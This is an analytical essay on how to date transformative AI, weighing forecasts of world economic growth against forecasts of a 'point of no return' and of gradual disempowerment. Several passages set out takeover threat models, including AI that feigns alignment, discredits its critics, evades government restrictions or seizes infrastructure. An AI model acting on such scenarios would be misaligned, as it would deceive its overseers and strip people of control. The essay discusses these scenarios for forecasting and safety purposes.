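# Forecasting transformative AI: economic growth or loss of control as the target

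## Two ways to date transformative AI

Researchers use the term transformative AI for AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and they call forecasts of its arrival AI timelines. Forecasters have not agreed on which event to date. Some date an economic event, usually a sharp rise in the growth of world output. Others date a danger, such as the moment when AI causes a catastrophe or when people can no longer prevent one. The choice matters because the two events could fall many years apart.

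Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who has worked at the research institute Epoch AI, was known for expecting transformative AI late. In December 2022 he moved his forecast closer in *Updating my AI timelines*, which dated transformative AI by the growth of the world economy. A commenter replied that forecasters should instead date the risk, since that is what they care about. The commenter argued that growth forecasts raise economic questions whose answers need not change the odds of an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects), and credited the point to the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who had made it at length in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*.

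Barnett agreed that the risk is probably the more important variable, but he thought it was hard to date. If AI improves continuously, he wrote, the catastrophe might be a slow takeover of human institutions, and it would be hard to say exactly when people lost control. He called predicting economic growth "the easy way out of this problem" and admitted that it was not ideal.

The commenter's complaint is about relevance and Barnett's defence is about measurement, so both can be right. How much a forecaster gives up by choosing one target over the other depends on how each target is defined.

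### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. The growth rates in this debate are real, meaning they are adjusted for inflation.

A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time. If output grows by a fraction *g* every year, it doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, output doubles in about 23 years. At 15% it doubles in 5 years, at 19% in 4, at 30% in about 2.6, and at 100% in one. Growth of 3% a year multiplies output a little more than tenfold over an 80-year lifetime, and growth of 30% does so in about nine years.

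Barnett pointed out that world output has never grown by 30% in a year, and that some countries have reached about 14% a few times, but never while at the technological frontier. He called 30% growth a very high bar and said that, by that standard, the internet and the technology boom of the 1990s barely mattered.

### The competing definitions

Ajeya Cotra, while a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI (TAI) as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Kokotajlo quotes this definition and says it seems to be the standard one. Another of his posts, *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, has a longer quotation, in which Cotra adds that if such software arrives in a given year, the world economy would more than double within four years.

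Starting from today's growth of 3% a year, the four-year doubling in Cotra's definition is easier to reach than the tenfold increase in growth. A tenfold increase means 30% a year, at which output nearly triples in four years. Doubling in four years takes only 19% a year, which is ten times a baseline of 1.9%.

Barnett dates transformative AI to the first year in which GWP grows by more than 30% "as measured from a prior peak", or in which an event of comparable significance happens. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against such growth, explains that real GWP must exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. This rule excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and output climbed back to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 36%, but the world would still be poorer than before the disaster. Under the rule, output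 would have to pass 130. The review also ties the target to official statistics, and requires that the agencies measure at least as well as those in today's leading economies do, for instance in how they count new kinds of product. A forecaster who adopts this definition is therefore predicting a published number, which depends on what statisticians record as well as on what AI does.

The second half of Barnett's definition is looser. He did not list the events that would count as comparable, but in a reply he said that meeting his bar would take a radical change in the way people live, "or something that makes us go extinct". His timeline therefore covers extinction as well as economic growth.

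Paul Christiano, a researcher known for early work on training AI from human feedback, proposed a test for whether takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to far beyond human ability, is slow or fast. The test concerns the shape of the change more than its date. As Kokotajlo reports it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling starts. Growth of 10%, 15%, 25% and 30% in successive years would pass, because output would slightly more than double. A jump from 3% to 300% would fail. In a forum comment, Christiano wrote that he does not often think about timelines for artificial general intelligence under a demanding definition, and thinks instead about transformative AI, which he describes by its economic impact.

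Kokotajlo wants to forecast the point of no return instead, which he defines as the day on which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could be the day someone deploys a dangerous system or the day its training ends, or it could come years earlier if less advanced systems have already changed the course of events for the worse. It need not involve a visible takeover, and its definition includes no economic measure. Kokotajlo adds that it probably won't literally be a day, and that people will more likely lose their influence over the future across an extended period. This is close to Barnett's worry about slow takeovers, though Kokotajlo does not treat it as a reason to forecast something else.

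### Actual growth, potential growth and loss of control

These definitions pick out three kinds of event, and people who argue about timelines often slide from one to another without noticing.

Barnett's 30% year and Christiano's four-year doubling both concern actual growth. Anyone can check them against the statistics afterwards, which makes them good subjects for bets. But when growth reaches these thresholds depends on much more than the ability of AI systems. Firms have to buy the systems and reorganise around them, factories have to be built, and governments have to permit all this. Economists have found that general-purpose technologies can take decades to go from obvious promise to measurable effect. Barnett said this research was one of the main reasons for his long timelines.

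Cotra's definition concerns the growth that would happen under full use. The clause about profitability removes the adoption lag, the delay between a technology being able to do something and its wide use in the economy, so the definition is closer to a description of the software itself. But nobody can directly observe whether software meets it. If firms were slow to adopt, the software could exist for years while output grew at 3%, and forecasters would have to argue about what full use would have done.

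Loss of control requires neither kind of growth. An AI system might be capable enough to end human control while still too expensive, or too narrow in its abilities, to speed up the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance the point of no return will come years before growth rises, partly because winning a political struggle may take less time than rebuilding an economy. He says it could also come years afterwards.

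Kokotajlo reports two arguments he has heard, both of which depend on switching between targets. One is that anyone who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 must also see nearly a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by 8% a year by 2025, since progress is usually continuous. The other is that transformative AI must be more than five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding noticeably to growth. Each argument might work if transformative AI meant growth that has already happened. Under Cotra's definition, both also need the premise that adoption keeps pace with ability, which the people making them did not supply.

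Kokotajlo did something similar himself, as an exercise. The economist David Roodman had fitted a model to the long history of world output and projected it forward. Kokotajlo used a ruler to estimate that output on the median path doubles between 2037 and 2040. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* therefore concludes that transformative AI by Cotra's definition would arrive around 2037. But Roodman's curve shows actual output, while Cotra's definition is about potential output, so the two give the same year only if the world adopts the software more or less at once. With an adoption lag of five years, the software on that path would have to exist by about 2032. Kokotajlo warned readers not to use the exercise as a forecast, but for other reasons, including that the model's predicted date of runaway growth had kept moving later for decades.

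### How one person can hold two timelines

Barnett's median date for transformative AI, under his definition, was 2047, while his mode, the single most likely year, was around 2035. The gap surprised one reader, who thought the mode much too early. Barnett explained that his model produced a highly skewed distribution, with a peak in the near future and a long tail of later dates.

The figures also include adjustments from outside the model. Assuming no delays, his median was 2037 and his mode 2029. He then added several years for regulation, for catastrophes unrelated to AI, and for a 15% chance that the picture was fundamentally wrong. He thought regulation alone might cause a delay of 3 to 10 years, though he had earlier imagined 20. Without such delays, he was inclined to bet weakly on transformative AI before 2039.

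Some of those allowances do not apply to a danger timeline. Another participant in the discussion expected that rules against replacing workers with AI would delay its broad use without much delaying the time at which it could cause a catastrophe. Most of the economy might still run on human labour at that point. Someone replied that taxes on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI, would delay both. The participant agreed but thought that rules to slow the most dangerous systems would be much harder to pass. If that is right, part of the ten-year gap between Barnett's two medians reflects labour law and has little to do with risk. Barnett did not say how large that part is.

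Barnett wrote that AI could likely be competent, general and dangerous well before it had the potential to push world growth above 30%. This goes further than saying that firms will be slow to adopt AI, because it puts dangerous AI before even the potential for explosive growth. He gave no date for dangerous AI, saying only that his timeline for artificial general intelligence might be quite a lot shorter than 2047, depending on the definition.

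His two timelines can be only so far apart. If extinction counts as an event of comparable significance, an extinction in 2030 would meet his definition that year, with or without economic growth. His median of 2047 therefore implies that he gave no more than even odds to human extinction before then. He could consistently give a much earlier date for AI that is able to cause a catastrophe, or for a loss of control that nobody recognises as a historic event when it happens.

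Later forecasts are hard to compare with the one from 2022 because the targets changed. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett's median for growth above 5% in the United States was 2035 to 2040, while his colleague Ege Erdil's was 2055 to 2060. An economy that grows by 5% a year doubles in 14 years, which is far from explosive, so Barnett's earlier date might reflect the lower threshold rather than a change of mind. In the dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for when AI could do 99% of current fully remote jobs. Like Cotra's definition, that question is about what AI could do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE is software engineering) gives a probability a bit below 30% that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. None of these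 forecasts is about 30% growth or loss of control.

### Who uses the dates

Some people use timelines to choose a career. The forum user aogara, who was an intern at the Center for AI Safety, thought a slowdown in AI progress was possible, perhaps even likely. But he focused mostly on scenarios in which human-level AI transforms the world within a few years, because he judged them the most dangerous and the most neglected. Someone who reasons this way needs to forecast when AI will become dangerous, and cares more about the chance of that happening in the next few years than about the median date.

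Safety work that finishes after the point of no return can do little good by definition, which is why Kokotajlo calls that point the one that matters for planning. A research group that took 2047 as its deadline in 2022 would have thought it had time to train a generation of students. But the mode of Barnett's forecast without delays was about seven years away, and that forecast was for economic transformation, so the point of no return could come even earlier.

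Governments have reasons to want both kinds of forecast. A finance ministry that needs to know when income from wages will shrink should forecast actual growth and adoption, including the effects of regulation, because those determine its revenue. The same forecast would mislead a regulator deciding how soon to require tests for dangerous abilities. The regulator would seem to have 25 years to act, even though the forecaster expected dangerous AI well before then.

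## The argument for forecasting the point of no return

Kokotajlo argued for forecasting the point of no return in two posts from late 2020, when he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. The October post is about the purpose of forecasting, and the December post is about whether economic growth is a good proxy for what people want to know.

### The end of useful action

Kokotajlo wrote *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) because timelines kept coming up when people discussed their careers. If an AI takeover is near, a career plan that takes many years to be useful is a bad one. Kokotajlo accepted this but thought people were using the wrong date. They pictured takeover as AI systems in firm political control of the world, ordering people about and monopolising violence. He argued that people could lose the chance to prevent that outcome years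 earlier, and gave three examples.

In the most direct scenario, a developer has built a superhuman agent and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it, that is, make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Other developers will soon have their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the risk. They will release theirs, and only other unaligned systems could oppose them. Kokotajlo considers the outcome already settled at that point, even if the conquest takes years.

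Another example involves only weak, narrow AI systems. They spread through the economy and begin a slow takeoff, while capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques. So much money is at stake that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow AI development or keep AI out of positions of power. People who care about the risk wish they had built a movement earlier, when they would have faced less resistance.

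In the remaining example, AI is good at persuasion but little else. Persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community working on AI risk breaks up or gets worse at seeking the truth.

In the situation with the confined agent, people have no technical remedy in the time available. The other two situations depend on political deadlock, which sometimes breaks. A bad enough accident might turn voters against the AI companies, and the supposed point of no return would then prove reversible after a few bad years. Forecasting this target therefore requires forecasting politics as well as technology.

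Kokotajlo supports the idea with a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord about existential risk in general. Ord observed that the effects of climate change come after a long delay, so humanity could pass the point of no return before the catastrophe itself. He recommended focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event. This seems right for anyone planning work to reduce the risk.

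### Two capabilities and two lags

A growth forecast would still be useful to such a person if growth and the point of no return came at about the same time. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argues there is no good reason to expect this.

He first argues that faster world growth would be an effect of advances in AI. He thinks nothing else is likely to speed up growth within about twenty years, since space mining, fusion power and 3D printing all look too remote or too small. Using GDP trends to predict AI, he says, is like extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. This also answers people who say that transformative AI must be very unlikely because growth has stagnated over the past century. On his account, the stagnation shows only that the technology hasn't yet had its effect.

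The point of no return would be an effect of AI too, but it might need different abilities and a different amount of time. Write *C* for the date at which AI gains the necessary abilities and *L* for the lag before they have their effect:

date of faster growth = *C*(growth) + *L*(growth)

date of the point of no return = *C*(control) + *L*(control)

Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

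gap = [*C*(growth) − *C*(control)] + [*L*(growth) − *L*(control)]

The two dates coincide if both brackets are zero or happen to cancel. Suppose AI that can speed up the economy exists in 2030 and takes six years to spread, while AI that can end human control exists in 2033 and takes one year to do so. Growth then takes off in 2036, two years after the point of no return in 2034, even though the AI that can speed up the economy came first.

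Kokotajlo says "variance and uncertainty" are on his side, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the dates will match. That person must show both that the two sets of abilities are tightly related and that the two lags are similar.

That is only partly true. If AI research stalls for five years, both sets of abilities probably arrive five years late and the gap stays the same. If a forecaster's uncertainty about each of the four terms has a standard deviation of three years, and the four are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of six years. If the two capability dates always move together, they cancel out, and the standard deviation falls to a little over four years. That is still wide enough to make growth a noisy guide to the point of no return. But the spread doesn't show which date comes first, and Kokotajlo needs particular scenarios to support his further belief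 that the point of no return will probably be earlier.

### Ways to lose control before growth rises

AI might become able to seize power before it can transform production. Kokotajlo suggests that the skills for winning in politics or war could be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy. New abilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems, whereas automating ordinary jobs requires AI that is cheaper than human workers. No firm would replace clerks with a single very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run, but such a system could still be the power behind a political faction.

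Even if taking over and accelerating economic growth required the same AI abilities, a takeover might be quicker. Faster growth may require people to design and test new products and robots, then build factories and chip plants to mass-produce them. New firms also have to displace incumbents that have already paid their fixed costs. Wars are often faster. Kokotajlo notes that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, though he concedes that many wars take longer.

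Regulation could widen the gap between loss of control and economic growth. Kokotajlo credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for early warnings about AI takeover, with a scenario in which regulation keeps AI from transforming the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around the rules. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short forum post, similarly argues that governments might block any AI that isn't politically revolutionary from changing housing and medicine. A commenter on the post suggested looking for measures that would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP did not show it.

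An AI may not need to conquer anything if it can neutralise its opponents. In 2020 Kokotajlo described those opponents as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who wrote blog posts. An unaligned system would only have to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, and many high-status people would already be saying so. Rivalry among several unaligned systems wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since all of them would gain from silencing the critics. European empires, similarly, conquered other peoples while fighting each other.

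This scenario has become somewhat less plausible since 2020, because the critics are no longer obscure. *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, had millions of readers, including the US Vice President, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). An AI would now have to win a public argument, which is harder than getting powerful people to keep ignoring a few bloggers.

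In some of the scenarios, people cause most of the damage. A company or government project that dismisses AI risk might use its own AI tools to win the debate about that risk. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI research off the market, so that economic growth stays normal while dangerous systems advance in secret. Persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that safety and governance problems become far harder to solve.

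Destruction may also be easier than growth. Kokotajlo claims that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up the world economy. He doesn't name them, and the number seems high to anyone who doubts that even a nuclear war would permanently end humanity's prospects. But one such actor would be enough for the comparison to hold, and AI could add more by spreading destructive tools.

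Finally, AI could speed up research and development so much that newer systems overtake older ones before the older ones affect economic statistics. By the time AI tools lift growth above 3%, developers may have built several better generations, at least one of them able to end human control very quickly.

Kokotajlo relies on the number of routes to a point of no return on his list, since having more routes makes it more likely that at least one comes before growth. If there were six independent routes, each with a 10% chance of coming before growth, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did. But the routes aren't independent, because several of them require a very capable unaligned system that people trust, and learning to align such systems would close all of those routes. The list also omits ways growth might come early, such as cheap, narrow systems that automate office work long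 before any system can plan a takeover.

### The fork argument and two worked cases

Kokotajlo also sketches a more general argument. If the strategically relevant skills arrive together, AI goes quickly from being unable to do anything important to doing everything well and cheaply. In this classic fast takeoff, growth rises only after the point of no return, so it is useless as a signal. If the skills arrive separately, those that speed up the economy could come before or after those that end human control, so growth is again a poor guide.

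The fast branch of the fork supports the claim that growth gives no warning more strongly than the claim that growth gives the wrong date. Kokotajlo says growth would probably accelerate shortly after the point of no return, so a growth timeline would be late by perhaps a year or two, which is less than forecasters usually disagree by. On the other branch, skills could come in either order, but that doesn't show that they would come far apart. Someone who thinks that AI skills improve unevenly but are closely linked can accept the fork and still expect the two dates to be close.

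The December post also attacks Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling of world output that comes before the first one-year doubling. Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the first major point of no return:

- smaller failures that people can learn from
- many different kinds of AI system
- widespread alarm about the risk
- progress spread over many projects
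- a strategic landscape already made strange by new technology

He thinks these conditions are probably correlated with Christiano's test, but not strongly, and he describes a case that goes wrong in each direction.

In the first case, developers invent robots and self-driving cars that could raise economic growth, but new technologies take several years to spread, so growth barely changes. Meanwhile, weaker AI is very profitable, people are alarmed, several small disasters have happened and many developers are competing. Then someone builds a general system that only pretends to share its makers' goals, and it soon neutralises its opposition. Research accelerates rapidly shortly afterwards, and world growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though people had years of warning.

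The other case begins when a government joins with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's big computing centres. They build a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is poor at handling objects but good at science and at predicting people, and it quickly neutralises its opposition. Two thousand hours of its work, about a year's work for one employee, would cost $20 million, so few firms can use it. Developers need more chips, and the system must get past restrictions the government imposed on it, which may be the ones that had reassured everyone. Economic output therefore doubles over a four-year period before it doubles within a single year. Christiano's test counts this as a slow takeoff, though almost nobody outside the project had any warning.

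These two cases show that a doubling test can give a wrong estimate of how much warning people get, even under ordinary conditions such as slow adoption and high running costs. Neither case is a forecast. A defender of the test could reply that such cases are rare, and Kokotajlo has no evidence on how rare they are.

### European conquest as a precedent

Kokotajlo gives one historical precedent for a point of no return that came before growth accelerated. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. On his reading of a graph of Roodman's model, world output then still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Nobody in the year 1000 could have said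 whose culture would come to dominate the world, but by 1700 it was fairly clear, and people outside Europe could do little to change it.

He linked this to Christiano's description of a slow takeoff as like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years. So even in the scenario Christiano favoured, events as large as the colonial conquests might happen well before growth rises.

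One commenter on the post disputed the history, arguing that European economies were already extraordinary by 1700. The commenter cited population estimates from the Maddison Project, which compiles long-run economic data, because population growth is a reasonable stand-in for output growth before industrialisation. The UK's population rose from 2 million in the year 1000 to 3.9 million in 1500, or 0.14% a year. It then grew by 0.39% a year until 1700 and by 0.76% a year until 1820. Over the same periods, Spain's population grew more slowly and sped up less, at 0.11%, 0.13% and then 0.28% a year. The commenter's figures for the world, which are less certain, were 0.08% a year for the two thousand years before 1000, 0.09% until 1500 and 0.18% from 1500 to 1700. The UK was therefore growing unusually fast well before the conquests, and much faster during them.

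Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, because growth should rise there first. But he doubted that 0.14% was high. His table of world output, taken from Wikipedia, showed growth of 0.23% a year in the century before 900, 0.47% in the half-century before 1350 and 0.21% in the half-century before 1400. He thought an observer could first have suspected a new mode of growth in 1700, when the rate reached 0.40%. He added that he had picked 1700 for that reason, and that the point of no return had passed by then.

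The replier answered that short spurts were irrelevant, since populations grow quickly whenever resources are plentiful. Growth of 0.14% a year doubles a population in 500 years. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, but the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold. Recovery from disasters could not explain the UK's record either, because the years from 1000 to 1500 include both the disasters and the recovery.

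Kokotajlo conceded that his hypothetical observer was "seeming pretty silly" and that the industrial revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a disconnect between growth and the point of no return. He still considered scenarios with a larger disconnect plausible.

His own table supports the reply better than it supports the post. It shows world output growing by about 0.07% a year from AD 1 to 1000, 0.10% from 1000 to 1500 and 0.27% from 1500 to 1700, so growth nearly tripled while Europeans were taking over the oceans. It did not rise tenfold, as Cotra's definition requires, until long afterwards. The precedent is therefore evidence against waiting for a very large rise in growth, but only weak evidence against watching for early signs in the leading countries.

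The replier's modern version of the story supports the same conclusion. In this scaled-down version, US output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7, or growth of about 5% and then 10% a year, and events become clearly strange during the 7-year doubling. The replier did not find this surprising and wondered whether the two really disagreed. On either account, people could lose control before growth came close to 30%.

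A single precedent is weak evidence. Kokotajlo warned against relying on it and wasn't sure what in it would correspond to a failure of AI alignment.

### Christiano's objection

Kokotajlo later reported that Christiano had read the argument and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano's reason was that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Companies can deploy a new system, and the economy can respond, in the months or years before anyone builds a substantially better one. In the notation above, short development cycles make *L*(growth) small, and gradual progress puts *C*(growth) before *C*(control).

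This is a good objection to any lag based on the history of electricity or computers, because a firm can start using a new AI model the day it comes out without rebuilding its factory. The objection is weaker for construction, manufacturing and medicine, where equipment and law cause the delay. It also assumes that firms will use weaker systems widely before stronger ones arrive, and faster AI research gives them less time to do so. Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful but did not significantly change his position. He thinks most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where the point of no return comes first.

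Kokotajlo also pointed out that if Christiano's order of events is right and human-level AI arrives in 2030, the world economy should be doubling in 2029, after another doubling between 2025 and 2028, and signs of acceleration should appear even earlier. He saw no such signs. Christiano and Cotra mostly concluded that human-level AI was more than ten years off, while Kokotajlo mostly concluded that takeoff would be fast. Kokotajlo recalled Christiano saying that human-level AI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff.

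### The order of events in 2025 and 2026

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, Kokotajlo described the order in which he expected events to happen. Companies would first automate AI research, and the faster research would produce superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best people at everything. Most people would still be doing their jobs much as they do today when this happened, because the companies are aiming to automate AI research before legal work, for example. AI would run into the limits of the physical world only after that, and the companies would then build robots, which are useful for making money, beating China and taking over.

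He now expects the economic lag to be short. In *AI 2027*, the robot build-up takes about a year. He and his colleagues based this on how quickly the United States converted its car factories to make aircraft in the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster. He therefore agrees with Christiano that AI could transform the economy quickly, but he thinks only AI that is already superintelligent could do so.

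*AI 2027* ends in a takeover by 2030, after a boom in robots and output. A forecaster watching output would see the boom too late for it to serve as a warning, because by then the companies in the story already trust systems that they have failed to align. Kokotajlo drew this distinction in his first post, between the day of the takeover and the last day on which someone could have prevented it.

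By July 2026 he thought that loss of control was more likely than not if the race between developers continued. He complained that companies were automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they automated them last. He and his colleagues had also published an alternative called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI research. In this scenario, GDP is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33 and people stay in control. Superintelligence isn't built until 2040, seven or eight years after explosive growth arrives. He and his colleagues give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance, but it shows that a growth forecast can give the date of an outcome that people concerned about AI risk would welcome.

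Some researchers expect explosive growth without any intelligence explosion. In Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), an interview, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked together at Epoch AI, compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the industrial revolution a horsepower explosion. Besiroglu said that engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. Both men also reject the usual framing of the alignment problem. For anyone who shares their view, the transformation of the economy matters most, and there may be no earlier loss of control to forecast.

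Christiano now forecasts takeover directly. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and meaningful risk within six to twelve months. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He stressed that any number is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

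Christiano's near-term estimate has since risen. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as putting the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Christiano saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He thought people would quite likely lose the ability to control the systems at some point during such a rapid intelligence explosion.

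This leaves very little time for growth to come first. With the world economy growing by about 3% a year, output would have to grow by more than 80% in the next year to complete a four-year doubling within that year, or by about 25% a year starting now to complete one within three years. In the near-term scenarios that now worry Christiano most, then, humans would almost certainly lose control before growth reached the levels in his test. The means of takeover he describes would not need an economic boom either. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), they include cyberattacks, manipulation campaigns and new weapons, and AI could commandeer existing robots and infrastructure.

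This doesn't mean Christiano has conceded the general point. He thinks much of the risk lies beyond the first year, and if research slows, firms will have more time to put AI to work before anything can overpower them. His short forecasts are consistent with Kokotajlo's old argument because Christiano had already linked short timelines to a fast takeoff. He has mainly changed his view of how soon very capable AI will arrive.

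### Which growth targets the argument hits

Kokotajlo's argument is strongest against forecasts of realised growth, such as Barnett's prediction of a year with 30% growth. The date of such growth depends on abilities that a takeover may not need and on an adoption lag that may not delay a takeover. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates one such lag, the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it is under 3 years and a 50% chance that it is under 10, so someone who waited for the economic effect could be a decade late.

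Cotra's definition holds up better. Because it assumes full use, *L*(growth) drops out and only the date of the abilities remains. Kokotajlo called her definition much better than waiting for a year in which world output doubles. In his case where robots spread slowly, software that meets her definition could exist years before the point of no return, so her target would give early warning when the published statistics gave none. In his case where a human-level system costs $10,000 an hour, her target fails because the system takes control even though hardly anyone can use it profitably. His remaining argument is that a few expensive systems, or systems skilled mainly at persuasion and strategy, might be enough to end human control.

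Cotra's target is still unobservable. Share prices partly avoid this problem because they reflect the profits investors expect. When a commenter suggested using the shares of AI companies, Kokotajlo agreed that they were a significantly better measure than world GDP, though still not a great one. But investors can only price the profits they foresee, and a system that a government hoards, or that hides what it can do, would not show up in share prices either.

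## Gradual loss of control and the problem of naming a date

Kokotajlo's case for forecasting the point of no return assumes that people will lose their influence over a period short enough to plan around. In the comments on *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett defended growth forecasts by arguing that a slow takeover of institutions might have no date anyone could name.

Barnett's argument can be extended to a gradual loss of control. If firms, courts and ministries hand decisions to AI systems one at a time over ten years, and no single transfer is decisive, the forecast "people will lose control in 2034" has no resolution criterion (a rule for deciding whether the event has happened). Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the forecast was right, so nobody could score it or settle a bet on it. A forecast of 30% growth avoids this problem because people can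 check it against published statistics.

The argument depends on its premise about continuity. Kokotajlo expects automated AI research to produce superintelligence quickly, and people who agree with him can expect a fairly sharp loss of control. So part of the dispute about which event to date is about how fast AI will improve.

### Christiano's slow failure

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow failure that arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. Trial and error can show what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so measurable goals prevail over the others. In this scenario, companies get better at raising profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces get better at reducing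 complaints, eventually by suppressing them.

For a while people correct these failures by choosing better measures or adding restrictions. Then the system becomes too complex for people to reason about, so they automate the corrections too, and these also optimize for something measurable. Christiano thought there "may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. People would in fact be getting richer for a while, and countries that tried to slow down would fall behind.

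Part II can end more abruptly. Some AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them. They stop behaving well once the world could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or a serious cyberattack might set off the collapse, and historians could date it. They would find it harder to date the earlier point when recovery became impossible, because there may have been no visible event. Christiano also imagines military leaders who learn that they have lost control when an order is ignored, though the loss may have happened years before.

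### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because these systems cannot run without people. If AI takes over the work and the decisions, that dependence ends, and human influence could fade even if no AI system tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can buy things because they do useful work, and what they buy shapes what firms make. Firms that keep strict human oversight may lose out to firms that don't. Workers and employers also have less reason to invest in skills that AI might soon replace, which speeds up the replacement. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their share of economic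 influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas needed people to hold and spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. AI systems that create and spread ideas among themselves would remove that safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

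States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and a government that taxed AI profits and automated its police would depend on them even less. Fixing a problem in one system can also weaken another. If the state pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people keep their purchasing power but come to rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes or labor.

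In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who wrote the paper with Kulveit and others, drew a comparison with kings who began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. The British monarchy shows why it would be hard to forecast a date for such a loss of control. Parliament limited the crown's powers in the Bill of Rights of 1689. Queen Anne vetoed a bill in 1708, and no monarch has done so since. William IV dismissed a government in 1834, the last time a monarch did so. The monarchy plainly lost control, but any of these years could serve as the date, and nobody in 1708 could have known that the veto would be the last.

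### Replies to the gradual scenario

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz accepts the argument. He treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline even if developers succeed in aligning AI to its users, and he doubts that humans would survive it for long.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson was skeptical that all humans would lose power if alignment is solved. He pointed out that if wages disappear, income flows to the owners of capital, who are people, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earn. He expected power to concentrate in a few hands, but saw little reason why those few would lose it too. The main countries and AI companies have few leaders, and if alignment is solved, those leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Davidson guessed that a loss of power by all humans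 despite solved alignment was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

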